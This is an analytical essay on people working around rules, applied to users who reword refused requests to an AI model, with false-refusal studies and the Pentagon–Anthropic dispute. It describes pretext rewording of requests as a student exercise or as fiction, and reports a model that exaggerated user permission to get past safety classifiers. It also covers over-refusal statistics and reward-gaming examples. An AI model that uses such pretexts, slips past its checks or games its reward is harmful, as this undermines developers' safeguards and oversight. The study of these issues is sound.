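Employees who break an official rule may still try to serve its purpose. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company in the United States and Britain. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 described steps they took to protect it, but many also broke the security policy. Fifty-three said security measures had blocked their main work, and 43 said they had resorted to unofficial practices in response. Thirty-seven wrote down passwords for accounts they seldom used, but took some care to protect the note.

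The researchers called these arrangements shadow security. An employee who can't follow the official policy, or thinks she can't, puts together her own version that still gives some protection. One new team member waited about four months for access to the systems he needed, and by then he was about to leave. In the meantime he used his colleagues' logins.

Another employee described "the first trick that was taught to me". The company's filters blocked certain types of file, so staff got documents through by asking outside senders to change the file's extension, the letters at the end of its name that identify its type. This comes close to a workplace jailbreak, since employees disguise a legitimate item to get it past an automatic check and teach newcomers the method. The filter was there to keep out malicious files, and anyone sending one could have used the same trick.

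Line managers went along with shadow security because they too put productivity first. The three managers in the study said they had received no security training. Staff complaints often led to no change. Eight participants said their concerns went unnoticed, and 13 had seen no attempt to improve matters.

Kirlappos and colleagues did not treat the workarounds as safe. One employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, although other people can often recover deleted files. The researchers advised studying the workarounds, because each one marks a place where the official policy had failed, and designing something better with the people who used them. Their participants volunteered after reading a company newsletter, so the counts may not represent the whole firm. The interviewers also did not press anyone to confess, which probably lowered the counts. *Comply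 or die is dead*, an earlier analysis of 126 interviews by Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, also identified conflict with productive work as a central reason for breaking security policy.

### The forbidden tap

*Crime and Punishment in the Factory* (Bensman and Gerver, 1963) describes an American aircraft factory where the people in charge of a rule knew that workers were breaking it, whereas those in offices and hospitals may not know. Workers assembling wings had to drive bolts into nuts that other workers had already fixed in place, and sometimes the holes did not line up. A worker could then use a tap, a hard steel screw that cuts new threads inside a nut so that the bolt will go in. The new threads weakened the nut's grip and hid the misalignment. Tapping was the most serious offence against workmanship in the plant, and the company could fire a worker just for owning a tap.

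At least half of the workers in a position to use a tap owned one, although taps were forbidden. Inspectors knew about this and generally ignored it if the worker was discreet. Experienced workers and foremen taught newcomers to try the permitted methods first and to use a tap only when no inspector was watching.

Bensman and Gerver used the case to argue that people who break a rule need not be rejecting the organization's aims. An organization has several aims, and the tap let the factory meet its production targets while keeping a strict quality rule on paper. The ban still made tapping risky, so workers mostly saved it for difficult bolts, and managers could punish anyone who was careless or did it too often. Gill mentions an older idea, Alvin Gouldner's "mock rules", which staff can break consistently because nobody enforces them. The ban on taps was different because managers enforced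 it when it suited them.

A rule of this kind is convenient for management and risky for the worker. The factory got its wings on time, and if one failed, it could cite the ban and blame whoever had used the tap. A bank is in much the same position when it signs a developer's usage terms while a team leader ignores a file of jailbreak prompts. The bank benefits from the work, but the investigator has broken the terms. However, only the bank has agreed to these exceptions, not the developer. In the factory, the people responsible for enforcing the rule had tacitly agreed to the exceptions and could see roughly how far they went.

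The arrangement also removed a reason to fix the underlying fault, because the factory could go on producing wings with misaligned holes as long as workers could force the bolts in.

### Why hospitals did not learn from their nurses

The best reply to the repair view centres on the same difficulty. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) reported on 239 hours spent observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which they had chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 failures, of which 166 were problems such as missing medicines, broken equipment or wrong information, and 28 were errors.

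The nurses dealt with 93% of the problems by doing whatever it took to continue caring for the patient, and then did nothing more about them. One night-shift nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, along with several extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients had clean beds, but the other unit was now short, and the people who supplied the linen never heard that they had sent too little.

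Tucker and Edmondson called this first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving means also doing something about the cause. They set a low bar for it, since telling almost anyone who might act on the information was enough, but only 7% of the nurses' responses met it. In one, a nurse phoned another unit's manager to explain that a new colleague had left a specialized bed on the wrong floor. She began by apologizing and saying she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

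Most of the nurses the researchers watched for a full shift stayed on afterwards, unpaid, for an average of 45 minutes, so they were not lazy or indifferent. They lacked the time to look for the causes of problems, and 70% of the nurses interviewed believed that their manager expected them to cope alone. They also found it satisfying to solve problems unaided, which gave them less reason to involve anyone else. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that there was "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures". The same problems came back, and the nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per shift to them. Tucker and Edmondson concluded that a hospital's ideal employee would be a "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and then tells the manager and the supplier about it.

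Most of the failures in the nursing study were shortages and mix-ups, and a nurse who borrows linen isn't defeating a safety control and has little to hide. Someone who has broken a rule has more reason to keep quiet, so the reporting rate for jailbreaks may be lower than 7%, though this is a guess. Still, even a low rate could be enough for an organization that collected the reports. If 10,000 users of an AI model each met a false refusal and 7% reported it, the developer would have 700 examples to study.

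The barcode hospitals show that institutions can learn from workarounds. Each official override came with a reason, and managers discussed the totals at meetings. One hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines, and vendors changed their hardware and software in response to some of the researchers' findings. The hospitals learned much less from the spare wristbands until someone walked the wards and saw them, because the computer had recorded those scans as correct.

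### An analyst with a malware question

Suppose a security analyst at an insurance company finds an unfamiliar program on a colleague's laptop. She asks an AI model how this type of malware survives a restart, so that she can look for it on other machines, and the model refuses. She rewrites the question as a university exercise and gets a usable answer within a minute. She then finds two more infected laptops, but tells nobody that she reworded the question.

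On the repair view, she did her job well. Her employer pays her to understand malware, the infection was spreading, and waiting for an appeal would have left two machines exposed. She may also have kept to her own limits, as the employees in the shadow security study did, by asking how the program hides but not for working code. If the company disciplined her, the model would still refuse the same request and she would work more slowly.

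Tucker and Edmondson's findings suggest that the rewording would solve the analyst's immediate problem but leave the rule unchanged. A colleague who got the same refusal would have to invent her own story or give up. Their manager wouldn't know that the model is a poor fit for the team, and so would have no reason to ask the developer for an approved exemption. The developer would see what looks like a student's question that the model answered normally.

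The analyst is also less able than the nurses to judge whether the safeguard has failed. A nurse with a torn wristband can see that the scanner isn't working. The analyst knows that the refusal was wrong for her, but she can't tell how many of the people who send the same question are criminals. The developer may have accepted such refusals in order to stop attackers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If so, the safeguard is working as intended, and her experience shows that it blocks some legitimate work, but not that it blocks too much. The developer still needs to hear from people like her about how much legitimate work is blocked so that it can set the margin sensibly.

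She could have got her answer and also reported the refusal, roughly as a noisy complainer would. Anthropic's usage policy forbids bypassing a block but not triggering one, so she could safely send the refused question to her manager and the developer. Describing how she got past the block would be riskier, so a prudent analyst would report the refusal and leave out the pretext about a university course. The developer could then fix the false refusal for her colleagues, but it would not learn that a one-line pretext had got past its safeguard.

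## The view that the customer should set the limits

Some people think the insurance analyst should not have had to deal with the developer's rule at all. They argue that a lawful institution, especially a state, already answers to the law and to its own chain of command, and that a private company has no standing to add its own limits. In their view, a model's refusal to do lawful work is a defect in the product, and a user who gets around the refusal breaks no rule that anyone had the authority to make.

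Many supporters of this view work in US defence, and the Department of War made it official policy on January 9, 2026. An AI strategy memorandum from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth required every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use", as the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts. *Off Target* (2026), a CNAS working paper, quotes the strategy's judgement that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the objectives people intended. In a January speech, Hegseth said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", according to *Is Claude Too Woke For War?* (Uren, 2026).

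### Law, command and urgency

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, called the company's position "undemocratic". He said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, so no company should "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, took a similar position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses after the sale.

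Michael also worried about urgent situations. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. The California court read this as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, a crew with only minutes to respond would get little use from an exception that requires a phone call.

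FitzGerald and colleagues, whose company EdgeRunner AI removed most of the refusals from its own military model, argue that a model for soldiers must never refuse a legitimate query. But a model can't tell whether a query is legitimate from the words alone. On a closed network that only authorized soldiers can enter, the login mostly solves this problem, and a rule against refusing is reasonable as long as the login is secure and the soldiers follow their orders. The same rule would effectively leave a public chatbot with no safeguard, because anyone using it can claim to be a soldier.

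The worry about urgency applies mainly to refusals that the developer has trained into the model, because these could stop Claude in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the usage policy, which was only a contract term and could not have done that. Deleting a contract term doesn't retrain the model, so Claude might still decline some lawful uses even after a department won the right to "any lawful use."

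### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was already looser than its public one, and by January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The military policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without a human taking part in the decision. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while both prohibitions were in force.

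The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Axios reported in February 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their Pentagon work.

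A US raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro worsened relations. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude, whether Claude had been used in the raid, and had implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this. The California court later found it undisputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the department that the company had no objection to the use in question.

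On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging national security systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. The threats seemed inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

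Amodei refused, and on the day of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation, writing that the troops would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said he thought they were "very close".

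Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes. On August 27 the California court ruled for the company. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond, and had applied the designation to conduct the statute did not cover. The court set that designation aside.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore go on removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues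 that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. In California, the government's appeal against an earlier, preliminary order from March was still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

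### What the courts left open

Both cases were about whether and how the government could punish a supplier, and neither settled who should set the limits on a military model. The California court treated the department's right to choose any AI vendor as undisputed. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own lawyer told the appeals judges the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs. So the two sides agree on a good part of the customer's case, which is that no developer can force a government to accept its limits. They disagree about whether a developer may insist on those limits as a condition of sale without being treated as a threat.

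The courts disagreed about whether the department had reason to distrust Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court majority, held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorized. The California court saw no basis for suspecting sabotage. Anthropic could not alter a model once the department had deployed it, and the department and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it.

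Katsas's worry has some force even if nobody at Anthropic would consider sabotage. A customer can't read a model's weights the way it reads a contract to see what the model will decline to do, and testing finds refusals only on the kinds of request that testers think to try. But anyone who buys a model trained by someone else has this problem, and the department conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models of its kind.

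### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei gave the department two practical reasons for keeping the limits. He thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, he thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". In a January email, he said the proposed guardrails came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the military's expertise.

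Any manufacturer might raise doubts about its product's reliability. An aircraft maker can state a maximum load without claiming a veto over air strategy. But an air force can decide to exceed that load in an emergency and accept the danger, and the January strategy similarly accepted the danger of imperfect alignment. Unreliability alone is therefore a better argument for a frank warning than for a prohibition. The case for prohibition is stronger when the people at risk are not the ones accepting the danger, such as civilians near an autonomous weapon or Americans whose records the model gathers by mistake.

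Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Michael's complaint about democracy is directed at this reason and is most persuasive here, because voters did not choose Anthropic's values and cannot remove its executives.

The argument about outdated law is harder for the department to answer. Suppose the law lets an agency read anything that people post in public. When staff had to do the reading, the agency could follow only a few hundred people, so nobody needed a statute to stop it from following everyone. A model that can read and cross-reference millions of posts removes that practical limit, but the law hasn't changed. "Any lawful use" then permits monitoring on a scale that legislators may never have considered.

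Supporters of the customer's authority can reply that Congress should close the gap. Uren largely agrees, and thinks Congress should legislate some firm rules and set up continuing oversight of both the department and the developers. Until Congress acts, though, either the agency or the developer decides, and the agency has an interest in the answer. The developer also has a financial interest in the contract, but in this case that interest weighed against insisting on limits.

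Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticizes the military use of these models but also objects to Anthropic's role, arguing that companies should not make determinations that belong to states. A person can therefore want tighter limits on military AI without wanting a company to write them. The negotiations give some support to that position. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions when the department asked, and only its own resolve kept the remaining two in place, so a later chief executive could drop those as well.

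### Whether a model without limits would obey

Much of the customer's case depends on the model being a tool that does what its owner wants once the developer's restrictions are gone. CNAS gives reasons to doubt this. Its working paper treats misalignment, in which a system pursues an objective other than the intended one, as a military risk no matter who sets the usage terms.

In one of its examples, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using approval from people watching through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked to the viewers like a successful grasp. In another experiment, a program learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a course. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and still went right. Both systems would have passed a test that resembled their training. CNAS points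 out that war is full of situations nobody trained for, and that enemies work to create more of them. It adds that making a misaligned system more capable may only make it better at pursuing the wrong objective.

The paper also supports the customer on one point. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas military work can require secrecy, deception and force. CNAS concludes that armed forces need models that will do these things only when authorized, and that such models are considerably harder to train. Uren similarly argues that armies teach their soldiers military values, so a model that takes over some of the soldiers' decisions would need those values too. Removing the document that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's character would not by itself provide them.

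This weakens the idea that somebody can simply remove a model's refusals like a lock, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's limits were the right ones. Some of the most alarming behaviour that CNAS describes came from contrived experiments, and CNAS notes that misalignment in actual use had so far been less severe. A ban on autonomous weapons would keep Claude away from one kind of task where misalignment could kill people, but it wouldn't make Claude any better aligned.

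### What the view allows a user to do

If the customer should set the limits, it should do so through a contract, not a jailbreak. The Department of War took this approach when it demanded new terms and, after Anthropic refused, began replacing Claude. Customers can also avoid jailbreaks by negotiating an approved exemption or running a model whose weights they hold.

They can be slow. The official who spoke to Axios admitted that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications. Staff with a deadline and a model that refuses may not want to wait for their lawyers. But the argument from law and command doesn't permit them to go ahead alone, because it places authority in the institution. When a department accepts a developer's terms, those terms become part of its own instructions to staff. A captain who disguises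 a refused request as fiction is overruling his department as well as the developer. The repair view would be kinder to him, since on that view it matters whether he was competent, well-meaning and faced with a bad rule.

A private firm has a weaker claim than a state to set the limits. The fraud investigator's bank answers to regulators, but it has no public mandate that overrides the developer's freedom to choose its terms. The bank agreed to those terms as one company dealing with another, and it can buy a different model if it dislikes them.

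The view best supports the user when the contract permits a task but the model refuses it. Anthropic's military policy allowed offensive cyber operations. If Claude declined to help an authorized officer plan one, the refusal would enforce no limit that either side had agreed to and could fairly be called a defect. Rewording the request would still be a breach if the contract banned bypassing safeguards in general, as Anthropic's public usage policy does. The usual remedy for a defect is for the supplier to fix it, as happened when Claude refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. For emergencies, a contract could let staff reword a permitted request and report it afterwards.

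Even the most permissive contract of this kind covers only lawful uses. In a government department, deciding which uses are lawful is the job of lawyers and commanders, who can be held accountable for their decisions. A pretext that gets a model to accept a lawful request it would otherwise refuse will often work for an unlawful one too, and an analyst who uses it on her own initiative has not consulted the developer or her own institution.

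## How often models refuse legitimate professional work

Staff have little reason to invent a pretext if models rarely refuse their legitimate requests, so each of the three views depends partly on how often models refuse such work. Three studies from 2026 found refusal rates ranging from zero to 98.2%. The rates differ mostly because of which questions the researchers chose, and partly because of what they counted as a refusal.

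To measure false refusals, researchers need requests they know are legitimate and a rule for recognizing a refusal. To estimate how often staff encounter false refusals, they also need a test that contains each kind of request about as often as staff send it. This last requirement is the hardest to meet, because few people outside a developer or an employer can see what staff ask at work.

### A student competition in cyber defence

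*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to real work. The team, from the AI data company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Because the organizers had sanctioned the competition, the team counted every refusal as false. The study covers three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

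The models refused 291 prompts, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8%, for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses in a system's settings. It was 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for responding to an attack and zero for reading logs.

Models refused prompts containing at least one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. But single words explain only part of the pattern. Campbell and colleagues built several statistical predictors of refusal, including one based on a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning. It ranked a refused prompt above an answered one about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Another predictor, based only on whether the prompt contained an attack word or mentioned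 authorization, did so 57% of the time. A defender therefore can't avoid refusals just by choosing her words carefully. To stop an attack, she has to ask how it works, and that question is close in meaning to asking how to carry it out.

The team used a program that counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list. The list included "I can't help", but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which might easily appear in a complete answer about malware, so the refusal rate for malware analysis may be too high.

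Three of the researchers also read 200 replies themselves. They judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had flagged 50%, so the paper describes its rates as upper bounds. The overall rate may still be about right. The program's labels matched the researchers' on 160 replies, so it wrongly flagged 35 and missed 5 real refusals. If it made errors at the same rates throughout, about 65% of the 291 flagged replies (189) and 5% of the other 2,099 (105) were real refusals. The total of 294 is almost the same as the published count. The errors might not cancel out within a single category such as malware analysis.

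### Why stating authorization backfires

Some students told the models they had permission, for example by mentioning the competition or the "blue team", the usual name for defenders in such an exercise. The models refused 21.8% of these prompts, compared with 11.6% of the others.

Students may have been more likely to mention permission when they were asking for something sensitive, which would produce the same gap. To check, Campbell and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts to remove mentions of permission and keep the technical content. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. One student wanted to train a competition team and asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama refused, but it supplied an outline when the rewritten prompt asked for the same program for a "cybersecurity challenge".

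The effect is plausible but is based on few prompts. The published rates imply that only about one prompt in twenty mentioned permission, so the drop from 21.8% to 13.7% amounts to roughly ten refusals. The paper also describes the team as rewriting prompts that a model had refused. Models don't give the same reply every time, so some of those prompts might have succeeded unchanged on a second try, and the paper reports no test of that. The most dramatic figure is a 50% refusal rate for prompts that contained both an attack word and a mention of permission, but the published rates imply that there were only about ten of these.

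Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons for the effect. A justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned in training that attackers often pretend to be authorized. The second would be reasonable in a model that cannot check who is typing. Writing $A$ for an attacker, $D$ for a defender and $c$ for a claim of permission, the odds that a request comes from an attacker are

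$$\frac{P(A\mid c)}{P(D\mid c)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(D)}\times\frac{P(c\mid A)}{P(c\mid D)}$$

About 5% of the students' prompts mentioned permission. Suppose hypothetically that 20% of attackers' prompts do. A claim of permission would then multiply the odds that the user is an attacker by four. More caution in response would be justified on average, although it would be a mistake for every student in the competition.

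Whatever the cause, the pattern rewards users for saying less about who they are. A security analyst who truthfully explains her role is more likely to be refused than a colleague who simply asks the question. After a few attempts, she may stop explaining. She has not lied, but the developer loses accurate information about its users, and she has learned that being honest about her job makes the model less useful. It is then easier for her to start pretending to be a student or a novelist.

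Newer models may behave differently. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos accepts claims of authorization that it cannot verify "somewhat more readily" than Opus 5 does. Mythos is the same model as Fable, with looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic lists this finding in its assessment of misaligned behaviour, next to the model's willingness to cooperate with misuse. Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorization into account, but a model that accepts an honest defender's unsupported claim will also accept an attacker's, so proof of authority has to come from outside the prompt.

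The paper also warns that autonomous agents will fail silently after a refusal because no human will be there to rephrase the request. Some newer models look for ways around blocks on their own. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found a few cases in which the model got past a safety classifier or a faulty permission check, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had allowed. These and similar incidents made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions.

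### Questions chosen because models refuse them

The military study by FitzGerald and colleagues found much higher refusal rates. US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote its 221 questions without help from AI. The questions had to be realistic and common, but they also had to have a "high likelihood of refusal". The study comes from EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and also altered its own model to refuse less. Its paper concludes that armed forces need models built for them from the ground up.

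These are some of the results for the 31 public models, in percent. Three AI models wrote 1,500 variants of the veterans' questions, and the last column shows refusals on those variants.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank reply | Refused, AI-written variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 27.4 |
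| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 25.7 |
| Command R+ | 17.5 | 80.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.5 | 94.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 73.4 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 |

A deflection is a reply that changes the subject or offers only generalities. Campbell and colleagues counted deflections as refusals, while FitzGerald and colleagues kept them separate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly refused 33.5% of the questions, but counting deflections and blank replies as refusals raises its rate to 52.8%.

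The rates are sensitive to the exact questions, as the last column shows. Command R+ refused 80.8% of the veterans' questions but 30.1% of the variants. Models that refused more of one set also tended to refuse more of the other, with a correlation above 0.9. The benchmark is therefore better for ranking models than for predicting their refusal rates elsewhere.

FitzGerald and colleagues judged the replies in two steps. A program looked for phrases such as "I can't", and then a language model decided whether each reply containing one was a refusal, a deflection or an admission of ignorance. They had tried using the language model alone, but its safety training interfered, and it often marked full answers on violent subjects as refusals. The two-step method can instead miss deflections that contain none of the phrases. Three judging models agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time,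 but they could all share the same mistakes, and the team has yet to check them against human labels.

EdgeRunner keeps the veterans' questions private for security reasons, so outsiders can't easily check how typical they are. The results are good evidence that many models refuse a certain kind of legitimate military question, but they don't show how often a soldier would ask one.

### Questions about the rules of war

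In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on another set of military questions and found almost no refusals. They had language models write 519 multiple-choice questions based on passages from US guidance on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. One question is about what limits the decision to attack a valuable target when the attack would probably kill 15 civilians. Another is about how quickly an ethics official must respond to a query about a general's financial disclosure.

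Fifteen of the models refused no questions. The other six refused between 0.4% and 1.7%, and Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, at nine questions. These rates could be slightly too high, because Johns and colleagues counted as a refusal any reply that did not match option A, B or C, and a model might give such a reply through confusion.

The multiple-choice format made refusals unlikely, because models only had to pick a letter and could not give instructions for an attack. The researchers also checked the questions by hand to avoid violence, so that blunt safety filters would not distort the results. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B still refused questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of ordinary military terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent".

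### The same model at 0% and 95%

In the two military tests, GPT-5 Mini refused none of the questions on the rules of war but 94.7% of the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of the first set and 25.8% of the second. The two teams may have used different versions or settings, but the gap between the tests is far too large for those differences to be the main reason.

The choice of questions alone can greatly change the measured refusal rate. Suppose an army unit sends a model 1,000 questions. The model refuses one of the 990 about vehicle maintenance, leave forms and regulations, and nine of the ten about how insurgents build roadside bombs. A researcher who tested all 1,000 questions would correctly report a refusal rate of 1%, while one who tested only the ten about bombs would correctly report 90%.

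In general, if a share $s$ of the questions is sensitive, and the model refuses a fraction $h$ of the sensitive ones and $e$ of the rest, the overall rate is

$$R = sh + (1-s)e$$

In the example, $h$ is 0.9 and $e$ is about 0.001. The rate is 1% when $s$ is 0.01, 45% when it is 0.5 and 90% when it is 1. The military studies had very different values of $s$, because FitzGerald and colleagues sought out sensitive questions and Johns and colleagues removed violent ones. The competition's value of $s$ lies between theirs. Its prompts came from people carrying out a task, but they were defending against hackers all day, which few office workers do.

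Nobody has published $s$ for a real workforce. It is probably low on a platform like GenAI.mil, where most of the work is routine. But an average doesn't show how unevenly refusals are spread across users. In the invented unit, all ten sensitive questions might come from one bomb disposal officer. The model would refuse her nine times out of ten, giving her a strong reason to look for a way around the refusals, even though the unit's average refusal rate was only 1%.

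### Refusals on models of late 2026

The models in the competition study are two years old, and even the newest in the military study, such as GPT-5.2, have successors. Most evidence on current models comes from their developers, who tend to publish changes in refusal rates rather than the rates themselves.

Anthropic found "very low rates of over-refusal" in Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, and it reported a similar result for Mythos 5.1 in September. The September tests show that the model itself seldom refuses harmless requests. They don't measure how often customers are blocked, because Anthropic ran them without the extra classifiers that surround Fable when customers use it.

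Even with one model and one set of safeguards, the refusal rate depends on which questions testers choose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes results for Fable 5 from two independent testing firms. Artificial Analysis ran ten tests of economically useful work, and Fable handed about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

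It is unclear whether a handover to a weaker model counts as a refusal. The user gets an answer, but from a model that may not be good enough for the job. Artificial Analysis included the weaker model's answers in Fable's score, while Vals AI published two scores, one of which counted every handover as a failure.

Anthropic has since cut the number of blocks several times. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and in August 2026 it reported that an update had reduced biology handovers by about 85%. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. For Fable 5.2 in November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If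 those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity.

Together, the cuts would leave cybersecurity blocks at 16% of their original level (0.4 × 0.4) and biology blocks at 9% (0.15 × 0.6). These are rough estimates, because the September figure covers false positives and the November figures cover all blocks. The number of requests Fable still blocks can't be calculated from these figures, because Anthropic's announcements don't include a starting rate. An 84% fall in cybersecurity blocks could mean a drop from 50% of requests to 8%, or from 5% to 0.8%.

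Part of the September improvement came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1, unlike Fable 5, to look for weaknesses in a program's source code, so those requests no longer trigger a block. Anthropic also took a sample of real cybersecurity sessions with two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and tested how many of them each newer model's classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. Using real sessions avoids the problem of hand-picked questions, although the sample leaves out anyone who had already given up on Claude for this work.

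Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). His comment fits the earlier suggestion that switching models is often easier than jailbreaking one.

OpenAI has published less on this question. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. It also warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Neither statement included a rate.

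Even a published rate would depend on what the developer counts as a mistake. Anthropic's system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Fable's classifiers are meant to block most biology research and penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems. If Fable refuses to help a tester who has a signed contract, the block therefore does not count as a false positive, even though her work is legitimate. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research, although the same update had made it much more helpful to people asking about their symptoms or lab results. The large cuts in blocks may therefore have done least for the professionals with the strongest reason to circumvent the classifiers.

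## When a reworded request counts as a jailbreak: the Fable 5 dispute

When a model refuses a professional's request, the simplest response is to reword it. Few people would call every reworded request a jailbreak, but people disagree about which ones count. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 went offline for more than two weeks because of that disagreement, after researchers at Amazon reworded a request it had refused and got help with software flaws.

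### Four days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. The same day, it gave a small group of vetted partners Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable's cybersecurity safeguards that week and found what its researchers described as a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

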